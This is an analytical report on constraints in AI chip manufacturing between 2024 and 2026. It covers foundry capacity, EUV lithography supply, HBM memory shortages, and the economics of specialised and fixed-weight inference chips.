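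TSMC has since taken on slightly more of the risk. In July Wei said it had not invested in its customers or in their customers. In November its board approved buying up to $500 million of shares in each of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Tribune's *TSMC to invest up to USD 1 billion in Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). The sums are small compared with the cost of a fab, but the shares would probably lose value in any slump that left TSMC's plants idle.

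### Other foundries

TSMC's caution matters more because AI companies can't easily switch to another foundry. Wei says switching takes about five years, because a customer has to learn the new process, make test chips and wait for the foundry to prepare capacity and ramp up. He has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but foundries' design rules are different, which does prevent a quick move.

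Intel has the clearest prospect of adding capacity by 2030. Its Fab 52 in Arizona, which can run its advanced 18A process, would make around 40,000 wafers a month when full, according to Tom's Hardware. If AI chip designers got half of that, they would have 240,000 wafers a year, compared with the 380,000 that the four largest used in 2025. Intel now makes chips mostly for itself. Outside customers brought in only $307 million of its foundry division's $17.8 billion revenue in 2025, mostly for packaging.

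Samsung has had more success winning customers. Chiam and colleagues report that it will share production of Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips with TSMC and has begun supplying chips for Nvidia's data-centre products. These orders show that large designers are willing to use a second foundry, but the orders don't yet amount to a replacement for N3.

Chinese foundries are unlikely to add much capacity at N3 or beyond by 2030, because export controls prevent them from buying EUV machines. Wei estimates that a new company starting from nothing in 2026 would not reach high output until about 2031.

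Terafab, the plant that Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX plan to build, might move faster with an experienced partner. In October Wei confirmed that TSMC was discussing the project and insisted that TSMC would have to run any shared fab. Terafab could then use a proven process and trained engineers, but in practice it would be another TSMC plant and would probably take as long as the others to build and fill.

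Intel may be able to help sooner with packaging. Amazon and Google are adopting its EMIB technology, an alternative to CoWoS, for some of their chips. Wei said he welcomed the competition, because customers who can package more chips elsewhere can buy more of TSMC's wafers.

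## 2024 to 2026: lithography machines, clean rooms and memory as limits

A new chip plant can make only as many wafers as its machines allow, and an accelerator also needs memory from another company's plant. When demand for AI rises, cloud companies order more chips from Nvidia, Nvidia orders more wafers from TSMC, TSMC orders more machines from ASML, and ASML orders more mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss SMT. Each company waits to expand until it believes the extra orders will last, and expanding then takes time.

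Orders also swing more widely further up the supply chain. Suppose a foundry has 100 lithography machines and normally adds 10 a year. If it adds 20 instead, it ends the year with only 9 per cent more capacity than planned, but the machine maker's orders double. If the foundry returns to 10 per cent growth the next year, it orders 12 machines, and the machine maker's sales fall by 40 per cent. After a few of these swings, a supplier is slow to build a bigger factory.

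Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in a March 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI developers know how much computing they need, but Nvidia plans for a little less, and companies further up the supply chain plan for less again, in some cases half. He thinks most of these suppliers still underestimate demand for AI.

### How an EUV machine works

An EUV machine releases tiny droplets of tin and hits each one with three laser pulses. The first two spread the droplet into the right shape, and the third makes it give off light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Glass lenses would absorb this light, so curved mirrors carry it to the mask and then to the wafer. The mask and wafer move in opposite directions while the light scans an area of 26 by 33 mm, and then the machine moves to the next area. A wafer passes through once for each layer that needs EUV, and each layer must line up with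 the one below to within about 3 nanometres.

Patel says each machine has about 18 mirrors, each made of many extremely thin layers. A small flaw in a layer or in the mirror's curve ruins the pattern. At 60 machines a year, Zeiss has to make only about 1,100 mirrors, which is too few for mass production. Patel guesses that fewer than 1,000 people there do this work. According to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, Zeiss is its only supplier of optics, and Zeiss's capacity limits how many lithography machines it can produce.

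Cymer, an ASML company in San Diego, supplies the light source and has specialised suppliers of its own. ASML has about 5,100 suppliers in all. It assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it, which takes many months.

### How many machines ASML makes

Nearly all the EUV machines in use are the standard type, called Low-NA. A newer type, High-NA, prints finer patterns, but TSMC doesn't plan to use it until 2030 or 2031. The sales figures in the table come from ASML's *Financial performance* for 2025, and the capacity figures come from its July 2026 results (ASML, 2026). ASML said in those results that it would add 30 per cent to capacity in 2027 and was looking into another 30 per cent for 2028.

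| Year | EUV machines | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 44 | Sales, including two High-NA machines |
| 2025 | 48 | Sales, including four High-NA machines |
| 2026 | About 65 | Low-NA capacity |
| 2027 | About 85 | Planned Low-NA capacity |
| 2028 | About 110 | Low-NA capacity if ASML goes ahead |

ASML sold 113 new lithography machines in the third quarter of 2026, but only 17 were EUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Most of the machines it sells use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, an older technology. A figure of about 65 EUV machines a quarter, from an online forum, is roughly four times too high. It may come from ASML's sales of all new lithography machines, which were 67 in the first quarter of 2026.

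ASML has missed a similar target before. During the pandemic shortage, it planned to be able to make 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026 (ASML 2022), but its capacity in 2026 is still more than a quarter below that. The chip glut of 2022 and 2023 probably explains much of the gap, since chipmakers order fewer machines when their fabs are idle.

But once ASML was convinced that demand would last, it moved faster than Patel expected. In March he predicted about 80 machines in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030, even with very aggressive expansion. Four months later ASML was considering 110 for 2028. It told analysts it could increase output this much in its existing buildings, according to StatementDog's transcript of the call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Going much further will take longer. ASML began a large expansion in Eindhoven in September 2026, but the first phase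 won't be ready until 2029, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026).

The machines are also getting faster. ASML's current model has a rated speed of 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous one, and a version due in early 2027 will do up to 260. If all 85 machines made in 2027 were the new version, they would outnumber 65 current machines by 31 per cent, but their combined rated speed would be 48 per cent higher.

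### Machines per wafer and per gigawatt

The number of EUV machines a fab needs is

machines = wafers per month × EUV passes per wafer ÷ passes per machine per month

Patel says a 3 nm wafer needs about 20 EUV passes. He assumes that a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time, which gives about 49,000 passes a month. A fab that makes 50,000 wafers a month therefore needs a million passes, or about 20 machines.

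He uses the same method to estimate that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity filled with Nvidia's Rubin chips requires about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. DRAM is the type of memory used in HBM and in ordinary computers.

| Wafers for one gigawatt | Number | EUV passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 1.1 million |
| 5 nm logic and DRAM | 176,000 | About 0.9 million |
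| Total | 231,000 | About 2 million |

One machine does about 590,000 passes a year, so making the chips for a gigawatt takes 3.4 machines working for a year, which Patel rounds up to 3.5. The same machines can make chips for another gigawatt the next year. ASML's 65 machines for 2026 would therefore raise the world's yearly output of AI chips by about 19 gigawatts if chipmakers used them for nothing else.

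The answer depends heavily on the assumed speed. At the rated 230 wafers an hour, a gigawatt would need only 1.1 machines, and the fab in the example would need seven instead of 20. Machines in real fabs are slower because many are older models and some layers need longer exposure.

Epoch AI estimates that fabs made 3.83 million wafers at 3 to 5 nm in 2025, which allows a rough check of Patel's speed. Even if every wafer needed 20 passes, 42 machines could have done all the work at their rated speed, or 130 at Patel's speed. Patel estimates that 250 to 300 are already installed. Many of these make memory or chips at other process nodes, but chipmakers would probably not have bought so many if each one ran near its rated speed. Patel's speed is probably reasonable for the machines in use now and too low for new ones, since he deliberately left out improvements in speed.

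He estimates that three and a half machines cost about $1.2 billion and the gigawatt data centre about $50 billion. AI companies could afford to pay far more for lithography, but paying more wouldn't increase the number of mirrors made next year. ASML has agreed with its main customers on higher prices that will take full effect from 2028.

### Making AI chips without EUV

If EUV machines run short, chipmakers could make AI chips on older processes. Chinese companies already make 7 nm chips with DUV machines by printing some layers in several steps. ASML can make about 130 of the most advanced kind of DUV machine in 2026, twice its EUV capacity.

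Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, has a peak speed of about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly a third that of the first Blackwell chips. Patel argues that the loss in useful speed from using 7 nm chips would be much larger, because big models run on many chips at once. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, has served one of its models on 160 GPUs. Splitting a model across more, weaker chips slows it down because data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, but at about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips and a tenth of that between racks.

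As evidence, Patel says Blackwell chips run some models about 20 times faster than Nvidia's previous generation when each user gets 100 tokens a second. But both generations use processes from the same 5 nm family, so this gain came from better design and networking, not smaller transistors. Designers could bring some of that gain to a new 7 nm chip. Patel accepts this and thinks companies might turn to older fabs if computing becomes valuable enough to justify the extra cost and electricity.

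### Clean rooms first, then machines

Patel argues that in 2026 and 2027 chipmakers will be limited mainly by a lack of clean-room space for new machines, not by the supply of EUV machines. He expects them to have built more clean rooms by 2028 or 2029, when the supply of EUV machines will limit how fast they can grow.

Patel of SemiAnalysis says that when Google asked TSMC for more wafers in late 2025, TSMC could offer only 5 to 10 per cent more for 2026. Chiam and colleagues, also at SemiAnalysis, report that memory makers have the same problem. A clean room, which has to replace all its air every three seconds, takes far longer to build than a data centre, which Amazon has built in as little as eight months.

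The shortage of machines may arrive sooner than Patel expected. In October 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the company's planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, according to RTTNews' *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026). A fab due to open in late 2027 needs its machines by then, so some chipmakers could lack machines while others still lack space.

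The shortage may be less severe than ASML's order book suggests, though. Some chipmakers want to place orders for 2029 and 2030, much as chip buyers ordered early during the pandemic for fear of missing out. But Fouquet says chipmakers base their plans on long-term commitments from their own customers and expect demand for chips to exceed supply until at least 2028.

Faster machines help with both shortages. Tom's Hardware calculates that ASML's next model can do up to 21,600 more passes a month than the current one in the same space. At 20 passes per wafer, that is enough for up to 1,080 more 3 nm wafers a month, provided the fab's other machines can keep up. ASML also sells upgrades that speed up machines already in fabs, and customers can install these much sooner than they can build a clean room.

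### Why HBM uses so much silicon

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of DRAM dies with thousands of vertical connections through them. A stack of HBM4, the version that Rubin uses, transfers 2,048 bits at a time, about 10 billion times a second:

2,048 × 10 billion ÷ 8 ≈ 2.5 trillion bytes a second

Ordinary DRAM connected along the same length of the accelerator's edge would transfer 64 to 128 billion bytes a second, 20 to 40 times less. Because the edge is limited in length, the designer can't make up the difference by adding more ordinary memory.

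HBM's speed requires more silicon per bit. Its vertical connections and extra circuits take up space that could store data, and one faulty die can spoil a whole stack. If 99 per cent of dies survive stacking, 92 per cent of eight-layer stacks work, compared with 89 per cent of the twelve-layer stacks that Google and Amazon are moving to. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, rising to nearly four times with HBM4.

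A memory maker that switches wafers to HBM therefore gives up three or four gigabytes of ordinary memory for each gigabyte of HBM. Newer accelerators also need more HBM. Rubin has 50 per cent more than the first Blackwell chips, and Chiam and colleagues expect its successor, Rubin Ultra, to have about four times as much as Rubin.

AI companies could use ordinary memory for work that isn't urgent, such as tasks an agent runs overnight. Patel doubts they will, because customers pay most for fast answers and much of the accelerator's arithmetic capacity would sit idle between deliveries of data. His argument is weaker for buyers who can't get HBM at all.

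### Memory prices and the effect on other buyers

Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built few new fabs. In 2024 AI developers began to release reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer and have to keep data about all that text in memory. Patel says the extra demand took a year to raise memory prices, and memory makers took another three to six months to start building fabs, which take two years to build. That makes at least three and a quarter years from the first extra demand to new supply, with more than a third of that time spent before construction began.

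SemiAnalysis expects DRAM prices to more than double in 2026 and rise again in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026). The contract price of LPDDR5, a type of DRAM used in phones, has more than tripled since early 2025. Patel calculates that the 12 gigabytes of memory in an iPhone used to cost Apple about $50 and now cost about $150.

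Makers of cheap phones have less profit to absorb the increase. Patel says Xiaomi and Oppo have halved their production of low-end and mid-range models. He expected world phone sales to fall 27 per cent in 2026, from about 1.1 billion to 800 million. Chiam and colleagues, writing for the same firm in the same month, expected shipments of consumer devices to fall by only 10 to 15 per cent. Their figure covers more than phones, but the size of the gap suggests nobody knew how buyers would react.

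The difference matters to AI companies because weaker phone and PC sales release memory. Chiam and colleagues estimate how much:

| Fall in consumer shipments | Memory released, as a share of 2026 DRAM demand |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 14 per cent |

The 25 per cent case would release ordinary memory equal, in bits, to nearly 80 per cent of the year's demand for HBM. Used for HBM, the same wafers would provide only a third as many bits, or about 27 per cent of that demand, and fewer still with HBM4.

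Memory makers also have less reason now to switch wafers to HBM. HBM used to be much more profitable than ordinary memory, but by early 2026 ordinary memory was earning about as much or more, because HBM buyers had fixed their prices in earlier contracts. Chiam and colleagues think AI companies will have to pay more for HBM when they negotiate contracts for 2027. If they do, and memory makers switch more wafers to HBM, phones and PCs will become more expensive again.

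Memory already accounts for most of the cost of making an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending by the four largest designers rose from 52 per cent in the first quarter of 2024 to 63 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. Packaging's share fell from 19 to 15 per cent, and that of logic dies stayed at 13 to 14 per cent. Digital Today reports a 90 per cent confidence interval of 54 to 73 per cent for the 63 per cent figure, so memory very probably made up more than half. Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

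These figures cover only the accelerator, not the ordinary memory in the rest of the server. SemiAnalysis expects memory of all kinds to take about 30 per cent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, up from about 8 per cent in 2023 and 2024.

### When memory supply could catch up

Patel doesn't expect new memory fabs to make much difference before late 2027 or 2028. Until then, the three main makers have to find space in existing fabs. Micron bought one in Taiwan from a company that made older chips, and SK Hynix and Samsung are trying to fit more production into their own. Converting a logic fab to DRAM takes too long to help much, because the two need different mixes of machines.

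As they expand, memory makers also compete with foundries such as TSMC for lithography machines. ASML expects its sales to memory makers to grow by about 75 per cent in 2026. In its July call, ASML said that memory makers are adding capacity for both HBM and ordinary DRAM, and that newer generations of DRAM need more EUV layers. Each new memory wafer therefore needs more time on EUV machines.

SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. That is possible if demand keeps growing as it has, since the first new fabs will still be increasing their output in 2028 and ASML may not be able to supply all the machines they need. But SK Hynix benefits when customers believe memory will stay scarce, because they are more willing to sign long contracts at high prices. The industry's history suggests the shortage will end sooner. Memory makers are all expanding at once, as chipmakers did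 in 2021, and if AI companies cut their spending in 2028, the new fabs could lead to another glut.

### The tightest input in each year

The order is clearest for the parts of the chip itself. Electricity also held back data centres in 2025, and the podcast's host named it as that year's main limit. But a power shortage delays the use of finished chips without reducing how many factories can make.

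| Year | Tightest input for making AI chips | How long it took to ease |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | CoWoS packaging | About two years, until spring 2025, though TSMC called it very tight again in July 2026 |
| 2024 | CoWoS packaging | The same shortage continued |
| 2025 | CoWoS packaging until spring, then HBM | HBM was still short in October 2026, with new fabs due from late 2027 or 2028 |
| 2026 | N3 wafers and memory, because of a lack of clean rooms | Not yet eased, with the first additional N3 fab due in the first half of 2027 |

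## 2024 to 2026: chips built for one kind of model, or for a single model

By 2023 Nvidia's GPUs provided most of the gain Bostrom had expected from custom chips. Between 2024 and 2026, designers looked for another large gain by giving up more flexibility. Some built chips that run only language models, and the Canadian start-up Taalas built one that runs a single model. They had good reason to expect a gain, because a GPU running a language model for one user leaves nearly all its arithmetic circuits idle.

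### Speed for one user and total output

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of 8 bits, or one byte, each. The chip then reads 70 gigabytes (GB) per token. If its memory delivers 8 terabytes (8,000 GB) a second, about as much as a Blackwell GPU's, one user gets at most

8,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 114 tokens a second

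Each token takes about 140 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight, so generating 114 tokens a second takes 16 trillion operations a second. A Blackwell chip can do more than 4,000 trillion a second, so at this rate it uses less than half a per cent of its peak speed.

An operator can share the cost of reading the weights by writing the next token for many users at once. But each user's conversation also has its own data in memory, called the KV cache, which the chip reads at every step. If the cache takes up 1 GB per user, then with n users

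tokens a second for each user = 8,000 ÷ (70 + n)

Now suppose a designer finds a way to avoid reading the weights from memory altogether, so that the chip reads only the caches.

| Users | Tokens a second for each user | Total tokens a second | Total without reading weights | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | 113 | 8,000 | 71 times |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8 times |
| 100 | 47 | 4,700 | 8,000 | 1.7 times |
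| 200 | 30 | 5,900 | 8,000 | 1.35 times |

The same improvement makes the chip 71 times faster for one user but adds only 35 per cent to its output when it serves 200 users.

Real GPUs show a similar trade-off. SemiAnalysis' *Ultra high interactivity on Nvidia* reports a test in which raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's total output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. A company that advertises its chip's lead at high speeds may therefore be comparing the chip with a GPU producing about a thirtieth of what that GPU could produce at lower speeds.

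Speed for each user doesn't measure how much computing a fixed number of wafers can supply. It is still valuable, because programmers lose concentration while they wait for a coding assistant, and an AI agent that works through many steps finishes sooner when each step is faster.

### Accelerators designed by cloud and AI companies

Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium, Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA are the most flexible of the custom chips. They can run many kinds of neural network, and their owners avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin, but they aren't necessarily faster than Nvidia's chips. Google's TPUv7 has about the same peak speed as an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

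There are more detailed results for Jalapeño, an inference chip that OpenAI developed with Broadcom. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, compares it with Nvidia's chips on three open models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS. OpenAI supplied all the numbers, but the SemiAnalysis team watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's lab and confirmed that the chip did as well as Nvidia's on a set of maths problems. The runs used single requests of about 8,000 tokens with answers of about 1,000, which are easier to handle than the long sessions of AI agents.

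On GPT-OSS, Jalapeño's lead over Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell system, depended on the setting, much as in the example above. At equal speed for each user, Jalapeño produced nearly twice as many tokens per megawatt at the GB200's most productive setting, and over 50 times as many where the GB200 served only one user.

Blackwell is easy to beat for a chip that will ship in 2027. By Nvidia's figures, its newer Rubin system produces 5.4 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200. Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño still beat Rubin's published results per megawatt and roughly matched them per dollar. Jalapeño may improve further, because its results, unlike Rubin's, did not use speculative decoding, a method in which a small model predicts several tokens and the large model checks them together. This can cut the cost per token by a factor of three to five. Both chips were at an early stage,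 and Rubin's software probably had more room to improve than Jalapeño's.

Jalapeño's lead is smaller per wafer than per watt. Its compute die peaks at 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, while a Rubin die of similar size, made on the same N3 process, peaks at 17.5 quadrillion. Jalapeño draws 700 watts, and Rubin draws 900 to 1,150 watts per die. If both run at full power, Jalapeño has to produce 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens per watt to equal Rubin's output per die.

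OpenAI chose this balance because it was short of electricity for its data centres. The chip still needs N3 wafers, advanced packaging and a lot of memory. Its memory bandwidth of 15.4 terabytes a second is equivalent to that of six HBM4 stacks for one compute die. In the 70-billion-weight example, that would give one user 220 tokens a second instead of 114, but it would use more HBM, which is also scarce.

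### On-chip memory and transformer-only chips

Groq and Cerebras avoid the delay of fetching weights from separate memory by keeping them in SRAM, a fast type of memory on the same chip as the arithmetic circuits. SRAM takes up far more silicon per bit than DRAM. Cerebras makes room for it by using almost a whole wafer as one chip. Its WSE-3 is 57 times the size of an H100 and holds 44 GB of SRAM.

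In August 2024 Cerebras claimed speeds of 1,800 tokens a second on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, and 450 on the 70-billion-weight version. Willison (2024), an outside user, confirmed the first claim in *Cerebras Inference*, where he reported getting 1,833 tokens a second from the public demonstration. The larger model takes up 70 GB at 8 bits per weight, so it needs at least two of Cerebras's wafers. A single Nvidia B300, with 288 GB of HBM, could hold four copies of it.

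Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, measured 2,940 tokens a second running the 120-billion-weight version of GPT-OSS on Cerebras's cloud service, and 45 on an H100. Cerebras was therefore 65 times as fast but used 57 times as much silicon, a gain of only 15 per cent per unit of area. Neither figure is a good measure of total output, because the cloud service may also have been handling other customers and an H100 can produce far more than 45 tokens a second. But a 65-fold gain in speed clearly doesn't imply a 65-fold gain in output per wafer.

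Nvidia made a $20 billion deal for Groq's assets, according to DonanımHaber's *Nvidia'dan 48 kat daha hızlı! AMD, yapay zeka modellerini silikona taşıyor*. Outlook Business' *AMD To Acquire Chip Startup Taalas To Boost AI Inference Capabilities* reported that Nvidia presented a system built on Groq's technology in March 2026.

Etched, another start-up, gives up more flexibility. Its Sohu chip has circuits laid out for the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The chip can load the weights of different transformers, but it would be of little use if developers switched to another type of network.

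Liu and colleagues say chips from Groq, Cerebras and Etched are 4 to 20 times as energy-efficient as more general chips. That range covers three different designs, and the comparison includes ordinary processors as well as GPUs, so it isn't evidence that Etched's Sohu is 20 times as efficient as a current accelerator. A transformer-only design has limited room to improve on a GPU, because handling instructions took only 16 per cent of the energy in the H100's 8-bit matrix operations, and Sohu still has to fetch its weights from memory.

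### One model in silicon

Taalas builds a model's weights into the chip. The circuits that store each weight also do the arithmetic, so the chip doesn't need HBM or advanced packaging. Its first product, the HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B. According to Taalas, the chip has 53 billion transistors on an 815 mm² die, made with TSMC's 6 nm process.

Ljubisa Bajic, the company's chief executive, claimed in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the HC1 is nearly ten times as fast as the best rival, costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power. The chip generates 17,000 tokens a second for one user, but the size of its lead depends on which rival it is compared with.

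| Rival | Taalas's claimed lead | Speed this implies for the rival | Who measured the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 74 times | 230 tokens a second | Nvidia |
| Nvidia B200 | 28 times | 610 tokens a second | Taalas |
| Cerebras | 8.5 times | 2,000 tokens a second | Artificial Analysis |

The ratios come from Hardwareluxx's *74-mal schneller als Nvidia* and ITdaily's *28 times faster than Nvidia B200*. A GPU with 8 terabytes a second of bandwidth could run an 8 GB model at 1,000 tokens a second, so with better software on the B200, the HC1 might be only about 17 times as fast. The HC1 stores its weights in 3 and 6 bits, which Bajic admits makes its answers somewhat worse than a GPU's.

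Taalas ran its own speed tests on the HC1, but anyone could try the chip online. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, found it so fast that a video of it "would look more like a screenshot". This supports the speed claim, but users can't check the chip's power use or cost.

Results for a larger model are less certain. Wccftech's *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon* reports that the company has already run DeepSeek R1 at 12,000 tokens a second on 30 chips. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* calls this result a simulation, which seems more likely because R1 has 671 billion weights. Each chip would have to hold 22 billion, nearly three times as many as the HC1.

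### Storing weights in the wiring

Liu and colleagues, mostly from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, designed a set of 16 chips for the 120-billion-weight GPT-OSS. They haven't made the chips, but they explain how to fix a model in hardware without making the masks unaffordable.

If a weight never changes, a circuit that multiplies by it can be much simpler. At 4 bits, such a circuit needs about a sixth as many transistors as a general multiplier. Even so, the whole model would fill about 176,000 mm² of silicon and need over 200 different sets of masks, costing $6 billion.

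Liu and colleagues reduce the area by grouping inputs that have the same weight. For example,

3a + 5b + 3c + 5d = 3(a + c) + 5(b + d)

which takes two multiplications instead of four. Each unit in GPT-OSS has 2,880 inputs, but a 4-bit weight can have only 16 values, so 16 multiplications are enough. The weights are then just a matter of which wire leads to which group.

Those wires run through a few of the chip's upper layers, which don't need EUV lithography. All 16 chips can share the masks for the other layers (about 60 of 70), which cuts the total mask cost from $480 million to $65 million. The area falls to 13,232 mm².

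Liu and colleagues calculate from simulations that the system would write 249,960 tokens a second, 5,555 times as many as an H100. This comparison is very unfair to the H100, because the system's figure is a total for up to 216 users served at once, each getting about 1,160 tokens a second. The H100's 45 tokens a second is roughly what a single user would get if the GPU read the entire model for every token. At 4 bits the model takes up 60 GB, and the H100's memory delivers 3,350 GB a second, enough to read the model about 56 times a second.

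But GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its weights into groups called experts and uses only 4 of 128 for each token. A GPU with good software can skip the other experts. OpenAI's Jalapeño reached about 1,400 tokens a second for one user on GPT-OSS, slightly faster than the fixed design would be, even though Jalapeño can run other models.

### Output per wafer

If a wafer yields 40 working dies, as in earlier examples, its HC1s would generate 680,000 tokens a second with one user per chip. Each B200 uses two large dies, so a wafer yields 20 B200s, which would generate about 12,000 tokens a second in total at the speed Taalas measured. The HC1 is therefore 28 times as fast per chip and 56 times as fast per wafer.

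The result reverses when the GPU serves many users. Suppose each B200 runs the same model for 200 people, with short conversations that take up 0.1 GB each. By the formula above, with 8 GB of weights, each B200 could write up to 57,000 tokens a second. That is 1.1 million per wafer, compared with 680,000 for the HC1. A real B200 would fall short of this ceiling, and the HC1 may be able to work on several users' answers at once, but Taalas gives only its speed for one user.

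Liu and colleagues' fixed chips look better per unit of area, but how much better depends on how many tokens an H100 can generate at full load.

| H100's total tokens a second | Lead of the fixed chips per unit of area |
|---|---|
| 45, as Liu and colleagues measured | 340 times |
| 1,540 | 10 times |
| 5,900 | 2.6 times |
| 15,400 | None |

The 5,900 figure is the GPU output from the SemiAnalysis test, which did not run this model on an H100, so it is only a rough guide to what is possible. The claimed cost advantage is even more fragile. Liu and colleagues calculate that a rack of their chips would do 12.65 times as much work per dollar as a cluster of H100s, but this advantage would disappear if each H100 generated 570 tokens a second.

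Large models are hard to fit on fixed chips. At the HC1's density, a trillion-weight model would need 125 dies, or about three wafers. With 4-bit weights, the same model takes up 500 GB and fits in the memory of two B300 GPUs, which have four compute dies in total. The fixed version would have to generate about 30 times as many tokens as the two GPUs to save any logic silicon. In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the fixed circuits would also be idle at any moment, whereas a GPU can use the same circuits for whichever expert it needs. Splitting Infinity's *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* raises the same doubt about the area that Taalas's chips need for each weight.

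So these chips can run another 10 to 100 times faster for a single user, at least on small models. But none of these tests shows a tenfold gain in output per wafer over a fully loaded GPU.

Even without such a gain, fixed chips could add to the supply of computing because they use different inputs. The HC1 needs neither N3 wafers nor HBM, the two scarcest inputs in 2026. If foundries have spare capacity on their 6 nm lines, every HC1 they make adds computing that wouldn't otherwise exist and frees GPUs for other work.

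### What specialisation costs

OpenAI began designing Jalapeño in mid-2024 and sent the finished design for manufacturing in November 2025. Shan and colleagues call these 16 months extremely fast, but they expect production to increase gradually during 2027, with most of the year's output near the end. Going from the start of design to large volumes would therefore take about three years, which is also the upper end of Wei's estimate for building a fab.

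Bajic says Taalas can turn a new model into a chip in two months. A wafer normally spends about three months in a fab, so the company probably prepares most of the layers in advance and adds only the last ones for each model, as Liu and colleagues propose. Taalas hasn't yet shown that it can keep up with new models at this pace. The HC1 appeared in February 2026 with a model from July 2024. Bajic planned to put a leading model on a second-generation chip by the winter.

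Design costs are modest for a large AI company. Taalas spent $30 million on its first product, close to the $38 million that Liu and colleagues estimate for a model of that size. Their estimates rise to $353 million for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, and $462 million for Kimi K2, which has a trillion. Updating the weights of their GPT-OSS chips would cost $44.3 million each time. Even the largest of these sums is only about 1% of the roughly $50 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre.

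Chips for small models, made on old processes, cost even less. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for fixed-weight chips at 28 nm, estimates that a set of masks would cost $2 million to $3 million. For a model with 1.1 billion weights, each chip would cost $314 if a company made 10,000 and $66 if it made a million.

The larger drawback is that chips with short lives use up wafers. Suppose a fixed chip does ten times as much work a year as a GPU but is obsolete after one year, while the GPU stays useful for four. Over its life, the fixed chip does only 2.5 times as much work. If developers replaced the model every three months, the chip would do less work than the GPU. A model that stays in use for years, perhaps for simple and common tasks, suits this kind of chip much better.

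Owners of an HC1 can make small changes to its fixed model using low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour. But a chip with fixed weights can't train a model, because training changes the main weights repeatedly. AI developers would still need GPUs or similar chips to produce the next model.

AMD completed its purchase of Taalas in November 2026 for up to $2.9 billion, of which $1.4 billion depends on conditions, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026). AMD intends to use Taalas's technology alongside its Instinct GPUs. It expects GPUs to keep most of the market because they can run new models, DonanımHaber reported.

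### How much more efficient silicon could become

Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated the ultimate energy efficiency of ordinary digital chips in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. (CMOS is the standard way of building circuits from transistors.) They added the energy that transistors use when they switch to the energy needed to charge the wires between them:

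energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (C × L × N × V²)

Here C is a wire's capacitance per unit of length, which measures how much charge the wire takes up. L is the average wire length, N is the number of wires charged and V is the voltage. Because the voltage is squared, halving it cuts the energy used in the wires to a quarter.

Their central estimate is a limit of 4.7 quadrillion 4-bit operations per joule. The H100 does about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. Assuming that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, they found room for a 207-fold improvement. The uncertainty is a factor of about five in either direction, so the possible improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

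Newer chips haven't clearly moved closer to the limit. Jalapeño performs 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second at 700 watts, or about 19 trillion per joule. The limit is about 250 times higher. This gap looks no smaller than the H100's, partly because real chips save less energy by using shorter numbers than Ho and colleagues assumed.

Most of this improvement would have to come from new manufacturing processes. The estimate allows for voltages of 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today, and for transistors packed much more closely than at 3 nm. Foundries can't make such large changes within five years.

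Chips with fixed weights might go slightly beyond the estimate. Ho and colleagues based their lower limit on a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, while Liu and colleagues need only about 43 to multiply by a weight that never changes. Optical computing, analogue computing and reversible circuits, which the estimate excludes, could go further. Reversible circuits recover energy that ordinary transistors lose as heat.

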